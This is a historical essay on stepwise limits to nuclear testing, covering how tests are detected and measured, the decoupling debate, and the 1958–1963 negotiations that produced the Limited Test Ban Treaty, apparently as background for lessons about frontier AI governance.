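# From the Limited Test Ban to the Comprehensive Test Ban: stepwise limits on nuclear testing and what they suggest for frontier AI

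## Why states test nuclear weapons and how others detect it

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device for experiment or demonstration, outside war. The United States carried out the first in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. *Nuclear Testing* (2023), a tutorial from the Washington nuclear-risk organisation NTI, reports that eight countries have since brought the total to about 2,000. Efforts to restrict testing began in the 1950s and produced four agreements. The Limited Test Ban of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Threshold Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, caps underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, and the Peaceful Explosions Treaty of 1976 applies matching limits to civil explosions. The Comprehensive Test Ban of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Most states have signed it, but it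 has not entered into force, so it is not yet binding.

The arguments over all four agreements were mainly about what a government loses when it stops testing and how much it can learn about other countries' tests.

### What a test is for

A nuclear explosion starts with a chain reaction. Neutrons split the nuclei of uranium or plutonium, each split frees two or three more neutrons, and if few enough of them escape, the reaction grows rapidly. In most designs, conventional explosives squeeze a core of this material until that happens. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds a second stage in which light nuclei fuse. Only a nuclear test runs the whole sequence, but engineers can rehearse parts of it without releasing nuclear energy, for instance by imploding an inert dummy core and timing its collapse with electrical contacts.

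The official American list of tests, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives four reasons for them: to prove that a weapon works as designed, to advance weapon design, to determine a weapon's effects, and to verify safety. A weapon should not produce a significant nuclear explosion if a stray bullet sets off its high explosive at a single point, and laboratories ran safety experiments that recreated this accident.

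Effects tests use a nuclear explosion to study what it does to other things. In 1946 US Navy ships served as targets for an underwater explosion at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Later experiments were more delicate. The *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook* (Carrigan, Harben and colleagues), which the Livermore weapons laboratory prepared for non-specialists during the treaty talks of the 1990s, describes a tunnel in Nevada with a nuclear device at one end of a long pipe and electronic equipment at the other. Radiation from the explosion travelled down the pipe to the equipment, and a fast-closing gate then shut out the blast, which followed some milliseconds later and could have wrecked the equipment.

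The United States used reliability tests to confirm particular faults in weapons already in service and to certify the repairs. It did not explode enough weapons from its stockpile to calculate a failure rate. NTI points out that statistical confidence was never the aim, although concern about reliability weighed heavily when the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban in 1999.

States also test nuclear weapons for political reasons. A test shows rivals that a government has a working weapon, and it can strengthen that government's standing at home. For a newcomer such as North Korea, these effects may matter as much as the technical data.

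So a test ban affects some programmes more than others. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical study for the US government, found that the established nuclear powers had maintained their arsenals without testing and could probably modify them too, as long as they stayed close to designs they had already tested. France prepared for this limit by using its last test series, in 1995, to validate a warhead concept designed to tolerate small variations, and then based new warheads on it. For states with long testing experience, a ban mainly restricts new kinds of weapon. A state that has run few tests has a much narrower range of designs to rely on.

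### Yield

Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of 15 kilotons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (13 in older studies). The largest American test, Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons, a thousand times as much. The largest test by any country, the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba in 1961, had a yield of 50 megatons.

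The Threshold Treaty's 150-kiloton cap still allowed explosions ten times the size of Hiroshima. The Sedan explosion of July 1962, which was nearer that cap, released 104 kilotons under 194 metres of Nevada desert soil. It displaced 12 million tons of earth and left a crater almost 100 metres deep and 390 metres across, according to the earlier edition of the official list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2000).

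### Evidence in air, space, water and rock

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is hard to miss. Its X-rays heat the surrounding air into a fireball, whose surface cools for an instant and then brightens again. This produces a very short flash followed by a longer one, a pattern that neither lightning nor chemical explosives create. Satellites carry optical sensors to detect it. A small part of the explosion's energy travels as sound far too low for humans to hear. Wind also carries radioactive debris away from the test. The National Academies' *CTBT Monitoring Technical Challenges that Drive Research* explains that this debris may take days or weeks to reach a detector, and that rain can wash the solid particles out of the air before they arrive. Rain has little effect on radioactive noble gases such as xenon, so monitoring stations also sample for those. Fallout contaminates people as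 well, which gave the public a stake in nuclear testing.

The fireball fades with altitude because there is less air to heat, and in space there is almost none. But X-rays and gamma rays travel enormous distances in a vacuum, and satellites can detect them. Carrigan and colleagues report that the fireball and glowing halo of Teak, an American test at an intermediate height, spread nearly 1,000 kilometres and were visible from Hawaii, 1,100 kilometres away. Such tests also produce an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt power grids and communications. The Starfish Prime test in 1962 destroyed or badly damaged several satellites.

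Underwater explosions are easy to detect because water carries sound so well. In most oceans, a layer at a depth of roughly 500 to 1,500 metres traps sound waves and guides them for thousands of kilometres. The National Academies note that one kilogram of explosive set off in the middle of that layer would register on hydrophones around the world. It is harder to identify who conducted a test at sea, because a ship can set off a device in international waters and leave. The rest of the world may then know that a test took place without knowing who was responsible.

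An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and opens a cavity. If the explosion is deep enough, the surrounding ground holds in the flash and nearly all the debris. A rule of thumb from American experience puts the necessary depth at about 107 metres times the cube root of the yield in kilotons, or some 570 metres for a 150-kiloton test. Monitors are left mainly with a tremor, which they have to distinguish from something like 100,000 small earthquakes a year, besides the hundreds of thousands of mining blasts that seismographs record. The first treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where monitors could collect distinctive evidence at long range, but still allowed them underground, where the signal needed interpretation.

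### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

To distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes, seismologists start with location and depth. No one has drilled a test shaft 15 kilometres down, so any event below that depth is an earthquake. Seismologists work out depth from the arrival times of waves at several stations, and from the short delay between the direct wave and the one reflected off the surface above the source. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical matters, estimated in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that location and depth alone were enough to rule out a nuclear test for more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union.

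Differences in how explosions and earthquakes move rock help analysts identify the remaining events. An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions from a small region. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slide past each other along a fault that may be large. Both produce body waves, which pass through the deep Earth, and surface waves, which travel along the top. The sliding motion and larger source put more of an earthquake's energy into long, slow surface waves, while an explosion puts more into short, sharp body waves. Analysts therefore calculate two magnitudes for each event, one from body waves with a period of about a second and one from surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. When they plot one magnitude against the other, earthquakes and explosions fall into two separate groups.

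The method is less reliable for smaller events. Below a body-wave magnitude of about 4, the clouds of data points for explosions and earthquakes begin to overlap, and a small explosion's surface waves may be lost in background noise before they reach a distant station. If the signal is clear enough, the direction of the first ground movement offers another check. An explosion's first wave pushes the ground away from the source in every direction, whereas an earthquake's pushes in some directions and pulls in others.

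Stations closer to the source can record high-frequency waves that die out on longer journeys. This is possible within about 2,000 kilometres, which seismologists call regional distance. Explosions produce relatively strong waves at these frequencies and relatively weak side-to-side shear waves, which a slipping fault produces. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces a Norwegian recording in which waves from a Soviet test of about half a kiloton arrived while a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union was still shaking the instrument. The test was invisible on the ordinary low-frequency trace but clearly visible after analysts filtered out the low frequencies.

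In 1988 experts disagreed about how widely such results would hold across the Soviet Union, because few stations there shared their data. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that instruments often recorded useful signals at up to 20 cycles a second across most of Russia and all of North Korea. It also reported that in north-eastern China they had detected chemical explosions of only one or two tons from about 300 kilometres away.

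Chemical explosions remain hard to distinguish from nuclear tests, because a mining blast is also a small source that pushes outward. Mines usually fire their charges in a rapid sequence to break the rock more efficiently, which weakens the tremor and leaves a pattern that analysts can often recognise. A single large charge leaves no such pattern, so seismology alone may not be able to show whether the explosion was nuclear. The evidence then has to come from escaped radioactive gas or from an on-site inspection by foreign or international inspectors.

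### From magnitude to yield

A ban on all tests requires only that monitors recognise an explosion. A cap on size requires them to measure it. They take the height of the wave on the recording, divide it by the wave's period, take the logarithm, and correct for distance. That gives the magnitude, on a scale where one unit means a tenfold difference in ground motion. They then convert magnitude to yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

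magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The United States kept secret the constants it used to estimate the yields of Soviet tests from their seismic magnitudes, but the Office of Technology Assessment published a version of the formula for one type of regional wave and for wet rock like that of the Nevada test site: magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)², where Y is the yield in kilotons. The formula gives a magnitude of about 5.76 for a 75-kiloton explosion and about 6.00 for a 150-kiloton one. Because doubling the yield raises the magnitude by less than a quarter of a unit, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield.

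Geology can easily cause an error of that size. The mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs body waves more than the colder mantle beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The same device would therefore have produced body waves about twice as strong in Kazakhstan, and anyone who applied the Nevada formula without a correction would have thought Soviet tests were much larger than they were. This problem contributed to years of American accusations in the 1980s. In Nevada, where analysts knew the geology well, they could combine three kinds of wave to estimate yields to within a factor of 1.33, which for a true yield of 150 kilotons means a range from about 113 to 200 kilotons.

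### Decoupling

All of this assumes that the tester does not try to hide the explosion. The most serious way to hide one is decoupling, or exploding the device in a large underground cavity. When a device is packed tightly in rock, much of its energy goes into melting and crushing the rock, which generates strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the energy instead heats and compresses gas. The pressure spreads over a wide wall, so the rock flexes and springs back without breaking, and the seismic waves are far weaker. The idea dates from the late 1950s, when it caused a bitter quarrel at the first talks on a complete ban.

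The United States tested decoupling in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964 it set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in close contact with the salt, which left a stable cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. Two years later it set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. Comparing the two explosions showed that the cavity had reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 72, plus or minus 8. Most later writing rounds this to 70, or about 1.8 units of magnitude. At that factor, a fully decoupled one-kiloton test would produce roughly the same signal at a distant station as a 14-ton explosion, the size of a modest quarry charge.

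The National Research Council rejects the inference from this arithmetic that a 70-kiloton test could pass for one kiloton and escape notice. It calls the claim "doubly false" because monitors would readily detect a one-kiloton signal and nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons. Fully decoupling even 5 kilotons in salt requires a spherical cavity about 73 metres across at a depth of 900 metres.

The Soviet Union ran the only larger experiment. In 1976, at Azgir in Kazakhstan, it set off an explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across, left by an earlier 64-kiloton explosion. The cavity was too small for the yield, and the signal fell by a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Computer models tuned to fit Sterling had predicted a factor of 50 to 65. Calculations made before Sterling had also overestimated how much that test's signal would fall,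 predicting a factor of 125.

Even a well-made cavity muffles low frequencies better than high ones. For a decoupled one-kiloton explosion, the signal is reduced by a factor of 70 at low frequencies, but only by about 30 at 15 cycles a second and about 10 at 25, which is where regional stations are most useful. Hard rock, the only option in a country without salt such as North Korea, appears to muffle less than salt does. It is also full of cracks, and because a decoupled explosion does not melt and seal the surrounding rock, radioactive gas is more likely to leak out.

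Experts have drawn different conclusions from this thin evidence about how large a test could be hidden. Carrigan and colleagues calculated that the largest existing salt cavities could fully decouple explosions of up to 260 kilotons. But such cavities normally hold brine, oil or pressurised gas. The National Research Council objects that an explosion in brine would not be decoupled at all, and that a cavity emptied and filled with air may collapse. Its seismologists did not think the countries of concern to the US government could credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment, considering older instruments, had set the limit at 10 kilotons and accepted that a few small tests might go unidentified. The Council's later judgement seems sounder because it draws on far more regional data and gives weight to the evidence from Azgir. Still, the only nearly complete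 decoupling on record involved less than half a kiloton, so every larger figure is an extrapolation.

On 30 September 2026, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, the NNSA (2026), announced that it had set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of decoupled tests. The US government accuses China of carrying out a test of this kind in June 2020.

Instruments cannot detect explosions below a certain size, so whether a treaty is "verifiable" depends partly on how much harm a few tiny undetected tests could do. People who disagreed about the Soviet Union or about nuclear deterrence judged that harm differently, though they were looking at the same seismograms.

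### Did one limit lead to the next?

The agreements of 1963, 1974, 1976 and 1996 look like steps toward a complete ban on nuclear testing. The rest of this history examines whether each limit made the next easier to reach, made it harder, or made no difference. We can't tell from the dates alone, because the same order of events fits all three possibilities.

On one view, test limits had a stepping-stone effect, in which a modest limit builds trust, monitoring tools or legal duties that bring a stricter limit within reach. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a technical version of this argument in 1988, observing that treaties make monitoring more accurate because they include provisions for that purpose. It sketched a plan that began with a 10-kiloton cap and a network of stations designed for 1 or 2 kilotons, then lowered the cap as experience accumulated. The plan covered only verification,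 not politics. Evidence for a stepping-stone effect would include negotiators reusing the stations, data or inspection rules of an earlier treaty, or citing its promises as a reason to go on. It would count against the idea if the tools that mattered were developed outside the treaties.

The opposite possibility is a substitution effect, in which a partial limit takes the place of a fuller one. It may ease the public pressure that produced it, or move testing to where testing is still allowed. Evidence of substitution would include protest that fades after a signature, a count of underground tests that holds steady or climbs, officials who backed a partial measure because it protected what they most wanted to keep, and conditions attached to ratification. The Bush administration, at least, treated a completed step as a reason to wait. van der Vink and Paine, two American analysts of the verification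 debate, record that when the administration sent the Threshold Treaty and the Peaceful Explosions Treaty to the Senate in 1990, it declared that it could not consider any further restriction until after an undefined period of implementation.

The limits may instead have had separate causes, most obviously the state of superpower relations. If so, states should reach agreements when relations improve and fail to reach them when relations are hostile, whatever treaty came before. Carrigan and colleagues note that the talks on a complete ban in the late 1970s broke off shortly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, an event unrelated to seismology or the two treaties already signed. A period of better relations with no new limit would weaken this explanation, as would a limit agreed during a crisis. The three explanations can also be combined. A treaty might improve the monitoring that a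 later ban would need while also ending the protests that demanded one.

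## 1954–1963: from talks on a full ban to a ban that spared underground tests

From 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated for an end to all nuclear tests, and the American and British delegates were still asking for one when they reached Moscow in July 1963. Officials in Washington had discussed a ban that spared underground tests as a fallback since early 1959. The three governments settled for this Limited Test Ban because they never agreed on how to check for underground tests. A full ban would probably also have failed in the US Senate.

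### Fallout

The Castle Bravo test of 1954 turned nuclear testing into a worldwide political issue. The United States exploded the device at Bikini Atoll, and its yield was 15 megatons, almost twice the 8 its designers expected. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of 65 declassified American documents with commentary, includes a military study that put the area of life-threatening fallout at about 5,000 square miles (13,000 square kilometres). Some of the fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The crew developed radiation sickness, and one of them died.

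The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. Protest grew in many countries. In 2001, a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

President Dwight Eisenhower saw early that testing was hurting his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But the AEC and the Pentagon believed that testing kept the United States ahead, and he did not overrule them. The Soviet government first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957 on condition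 that both sides stop making bomb material and admit inspectors. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) describes the Soviet plan as propaganda and Eisenhower's conditions as certain to make the Soviets refuse. Meanwhile, the three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

In March 1958, a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised the White House that the United States would be ahead in nearly all classes of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve its lead. The panel also thought monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban on all but small underground explosions. On 31 March, the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that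 scientists should first work out whether a ban could be verified.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer. Scientists from both sides reviewed methods for detecting tests and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Their report did not settle who would staff the posts, or how an international control organisation would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

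This was enough for Eisenhower, who offered on 22 August, the day after the experts finished, to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three rushed through a last round of tests in September and October, and talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958.

The moratorium that began with those talks had no treaty and no inspectors. Eisenhower let its formal term expire at the end of 1959 and declared the United States free to resume testing, but he still held off. The three powers went nearly three years without a full-scale test. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960.

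In Geneva, Soviet delegates wanted each host country to staff most of the posts on its own soil. They also wanted a veto over inspections, but later gave it up. The Americans insisted on inspectors partly because they did not trust remote instruments. Eisenhower also valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society, which was close to what the Soviet government suspected.

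### The experts' agreement comes apart

The scientific agreement lasted less than five months. The United States had conducted an underground test series, Hardtack II, in the autumn of 1958, and the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests studied the seismic records. Its analysts concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and that many more earthquakes were the size of a small test, than the experts had assumed. The White House science advisers published the main findings on 5 January 1959. Soviet delegates replied that a political conference should not reopen technical questions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned at a White House meeting on 12 January that the Soviets would see the American reversal as a breach of faith.

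The Soviet scientists who disputed the new figures were right. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that the mistake went undetected for several years, until researchers in Vela, an American seismic programme, found it in 1962. According to Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, American officials now expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union, down from about two and a half times as many.

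Decoupling, or muffling an underground explosion, did further damage. Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and the best-known opponent of a ban, had argued since 1958 that a tester could do this. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, worked out the theory for explosions in a large cavity. A panel that reviewed it in 1959 estimated that hiding 10 kilotons would take a hole of a million cubic metres. The panel thought this impractical but could not fault the physics.

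That July Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that setting off a 100-kiloton test in a big enough hole might weaken its signal by a factor of 200, making it look like half a kiloton. To check every Soviet tremor of that size, inspectors would need to make about 1,715 visits a year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. Both figures were too high. The earthquake count came from the faulty Air Force data, and in the Sterling test of 1966 the cavity muffled the signal only about a third as much as Kistiakowsky had suggested. Small underground tests would still have been hard to identify, but Eisenhower's advisers had greatly overstated the problem.

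The fallback of a partial ban first appeared in January 1959, when John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, proposed banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until someone solved the verification problem. Dulles refused because the Soviet government could then break off the talks and blame the United States. Macmillan objected that any permitted testing would give new nuclear states a loophole. In April Eisenhower nevertheless offered a ban on atmospheric tests up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, but Khrushchev rejected it, saying he wanted a complete ban.

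In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the atmosphere, under water and at high altitude, but only those underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, or about 20 kilotons. The Soviet government accepted on condition that everyone also stopped smaller underground tests while scientists studied how to detect them, and Eisenhower agreed to a one-year pause. The leaders planned to settle the two remaining issues, the number of inspections and the length of the pause, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

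### Testing resumes

After John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, his military chiefs and the weapons laboratories pressed him to resume testing. A scientific panel found no urgent need to do so. In late July, as a confrontation over West Berlin worsened, he ordered preparations for tests that would take place no earlier than 1962.

Khrushchev was the first to resume testing. The Soviet government announced its decision on 31 August 1961 and exploded a device the next day. A Soviet diplomat told an American colleague that his government was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced American weapons programme. Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections, and Khrushchev rejected it. After the third Soviet test, Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground. "What choice did we have? They had spit in our eye three times,"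 he told his ambassador at the United Nations. Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the AEC, noted in his journal that Kennedy wanted the first American test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which yielded about 100 kilotons. The AEC could not arrange that in time, and the test on 15 September yielded 2.6 kilotons.

American atmospheric tests followed in April 1962. Kimball and Boese count 178 tests by the four nuclear powers that year, a record.

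After the moratorium collapsed, the United States and Britain refused any further unpoliced halt to underground testing. The Soviet government proposed one in November 1961, and several non-aligned countries suggested versions of it in 1962. The informal moratorium had kept the three powers from testing for almost three years, but its sudden end made another one harder to agree on.

On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British presented two draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva and invited the Soviet government to choose. The first would have banned all tests, with an international commission, a network of monitoring stations and a quota of inspections. The second would have banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and needed no international machinery. James Goodby, an American official who drafted much of the second treaty with Thomas Pickering,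 later told ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy, that by early 1962 he no longer expected a complete ban. His superiors approved the limited draft only as a fallback. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that it had the advantage of letting the United States keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

The Soviet delegates rejected both drafts. They made the substitution argument against the limited one, complaining that it "legalized" underground tests and would speed up the arms race. The Soviet government signed nearly the same text a year later.

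### Three inspections or seven

The complete ban depended on inspections. The Americans wanted the right to visit the sites of a few unexplained tremors each year. For three years the two sides haggled over the number of visits, as the records in Burr and Montford and in Jacobson and Stein show.

| Date | American and British request (visits a year) | Soviet offer (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
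| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12, exact number left open | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | inspections, number left open | none |

The figure of 20 was loosely based on seismology. American officials expected about 100 unidentified Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75 and decided to inspect a fifth of them. Vela then cut the estimate to between 10 and 15 events, so the standing request for 12 to 20 visits would have covered nearly all of them. In 1962 the Americans dropped the threshold, which brought smaller events back into the count. With 50 to 75 unidentified events a year, seven visits would have covered one in every 7 to 11, and three visits one in every 17 to 25.

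No scientist could say which of these rates was adequate, because nobody knew how likely an inspection was to find anything. In March 1963 Vela scientists told Congress that a visit had some chance of identifying an underground explosion, but that they could not quantify that chance. They had not yet tried their methods in a field exercise. William Foster, who led the US arms control agency, defended the higher number by arguing that a government would have to save one or two visits until the end of the year to deter late cheating, so a quota of three would leave it only one for most of the year. Within the administration, McNamara was reportedly willing to accept six visits, and Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle for five. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept,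 and the range of figures in Washington supports that description.

Khrushchev objected to any foreign inspectors at all. He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that the scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring spies into the country. The Soviet security service had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had passed military secrets to the West. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he also objected because inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

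A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made compromise harder. In October 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, privately told a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, that if the Soviet government accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower the number it was asking for. Soviet officials also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections, which Dean denied. Khrushchev later told Norman Cousins, an American editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy, that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he thought three would secure a treaty. When the Americans asked for more, he felt betrayed and did not think he could ask his colleagues for another concession.

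The sides also disagreed about what an inspection would involve. The Americans proposed that the inspecting country lead each team and that the search area be up to 500 square kilometres. Under their proposal, the host would fly the team in by a route it chose. Soviet delegates refused to discuss any of this until the Americans accepted the Soviet number of inspections, but the Americans would not fix a number until they knew what inspectors would be allowed to do.

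*Comprehensive Test Ban* (LBJ Library, 2025), an internal history by the US arms control agency, gives the dispute over underground verification as the reason a full ban was impossible in 1963. But a deal on five inspections might well have failed in Washington. Senator Joseph Clark, who supported a ban, had his staff survey the Senate in May 1963 and concluded that at most 57 senators would vote for the American draft with seven inspections, ten short of the required two-thirds majority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, called that draft inconsistent with national security. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections. So the limited treaty probably did not take the place of a full ban that was within reach that summer. If it did take the place of one, it did so later.

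### From the missile crisis to Moscow

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for some days. Jacobson and Stein report that most analysts saw the crisis as an important cause of the later change in Soviet policy, perhaps the most important. They also point to a technical reason. After the huge test series of 1961 and 1962, weapons designers learned less from each new atmospheric explosion, and both governments seemed to be losing interest in atmospheric tests.

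In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send senior envoys to Moscow. Goodby calls Macmillan the "unsung hero" of the test ban for keeping the effort going. Meanwhile, support for a limited ban was growing in Washington. On 27 May Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the full ban, introduced a resolution calling for an immediate end to tests that contaminated the air or the oceans. Its 34 sponsors included leading supporters of a full ban. Kennedy worried that the resolution would weaken his case for a full ban.

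Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June in a speech at American University. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to the Soviet Union and the Cold War, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, from the State Department series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, records that Khrushchev considered the speech the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev ruled out all inspections but said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also demand a halt to underground tests.

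The talks opened on 15 July. Averell Harriman of the United States and Lord Hailsham of Britain first asked for a complete ban. Khrushchev said an inspector who promised not to spy was like a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Harriman had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, but Soviet officials said all of Press's counterparts were out of town or busy. After a few days the delegates gave up on the full ban and worked from the limited draft of August 1962. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but did not make the treaty depend on it. The delegates initialled the text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

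Kennedy's strongest motive was to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he had warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have them in the 1970s. China worried him most. He told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond to the hints. The treaty suited the Soviet government because its quarrel with China was getting worse. The day before the talks began, the Soviet Communist Party published a full list of its complaints against the Chinese party. The Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would help to call the Chinese to account when they tested.

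Soviet officials most feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The United States wanted to create a seaborne NATO nuclear force that included West Germany, partly to keep it from seeking its own weapons, but Soviet officials thought the force would bring West Germany closer to having them. Harriman's instructions proposed that the United States and its allies would restrain West Germany while the Soviet Union restrained China. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, complained bitterly that nobody had consulted him.

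American officials did not expect the treaty to do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The arms control agency had advised in February that even a test ban would not be a significant obstacle to new nuclear states, though it would improve the chances of other measures against the spread. This was a stepping-stone argument, but the agency made it before Kennedy settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests. Some of his advisers saw that a new nuclear state could develop weapons underground, but still thought the treaty worth trying. Kennedy hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that American help might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle refused to sign.

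### The treaty's terms

The parties declare in the preamble that they seek "the discontinuance of all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time" and are determined to keep negotiating to achieve it. Article I states that the limited ban does not stand in the way of a complete one. The treaty sets no deadline for further talks and no penalty for failing to hold them.

Article I forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also forbids explosions in any other environment, which in practice means underground, if they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that debris from both American and Soviet underground tests later crossed borders, and that the two governments tacitly agreed to keep their complaints secret. The article also bars parties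 from helping anyone else carry out a forbidden explosion.

The ban covers weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion". The Western draft had allowed peaceful explosions if the original parties agreed, and the AEC hoped to use them to dig canals, but the Soviet delegates would not accept the exception. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, the president's advisers feared that opponents would misinterpret "any other nuclear explosion". Administration officials later assured the Senate that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war.

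Article II lets any party propose an amendment. If a third of the parties ask for a conference, the three original parties must call one. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including all three original parties, so each of the three has a veto. The Western draft had required two-thirds. The Western delegates obtained the simple majority as compensation for losing the exception for peaceful explosions, and they hoped it would help them restore the exception later. In 1991 other states used the article to press for a complete ban.

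Under Article III, the treaty is open to all states and takes effect once the three original parties ratify it. A new member can deposit its papers in Washington, London or Moscow. East Germany could therefore join through a government that recognised it, and so could the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan.

Article IV makes the treaty permanent but lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The delegates spent two days on this clause. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The Americans needed an explicit right to withdraw to satisfy the Senate, and they wanted the clause to name nuclear tests by other countries as grounds. Gromyko rejected that wording because it so clearly referred to China.

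There is no article on verification. Each government relies on its own instruments, which is why the text could be so short.

### The price of ratification

The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. On 12 August they endorsed the treaty on four conditions, known as the safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better means of monitoring other countries. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who had been in Moscow with Harriman, later called this a "high price" for their support.

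Teller told the Senate that the United States could learn what it needed to know about the effects of nuclear weapons only from atmospheric tests. Norris Bradbury, director of the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, accepted that the treaty had risks but thought vigorous underground testing could keep them small. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, while a military subcommittee warned of "serious, and perhaps formidable" disadvantages. Eisenhower supported the treaty on condition that the government carry out the safeguards.

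Kennedy put the promises in writing on 11 September, assuring the Senate leaders that underground testing would go forward "vigorously and diligently", that the laboratories would stay strong, and that the United States would resume atmospheric tests at once if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The AEC had exploded a device in Nevada on the day the hearings opened, and it exploded two more on 13 September. The readiness programme alone, with its ships, aircraft and Pacific test facilities, cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended it in 1993. Kennedy had committed to a larger programme of underground tests to get the treaty ratified, even though its preamble promised further talks to end all tests.

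The Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963.

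## 1963–1974: testing moves underground

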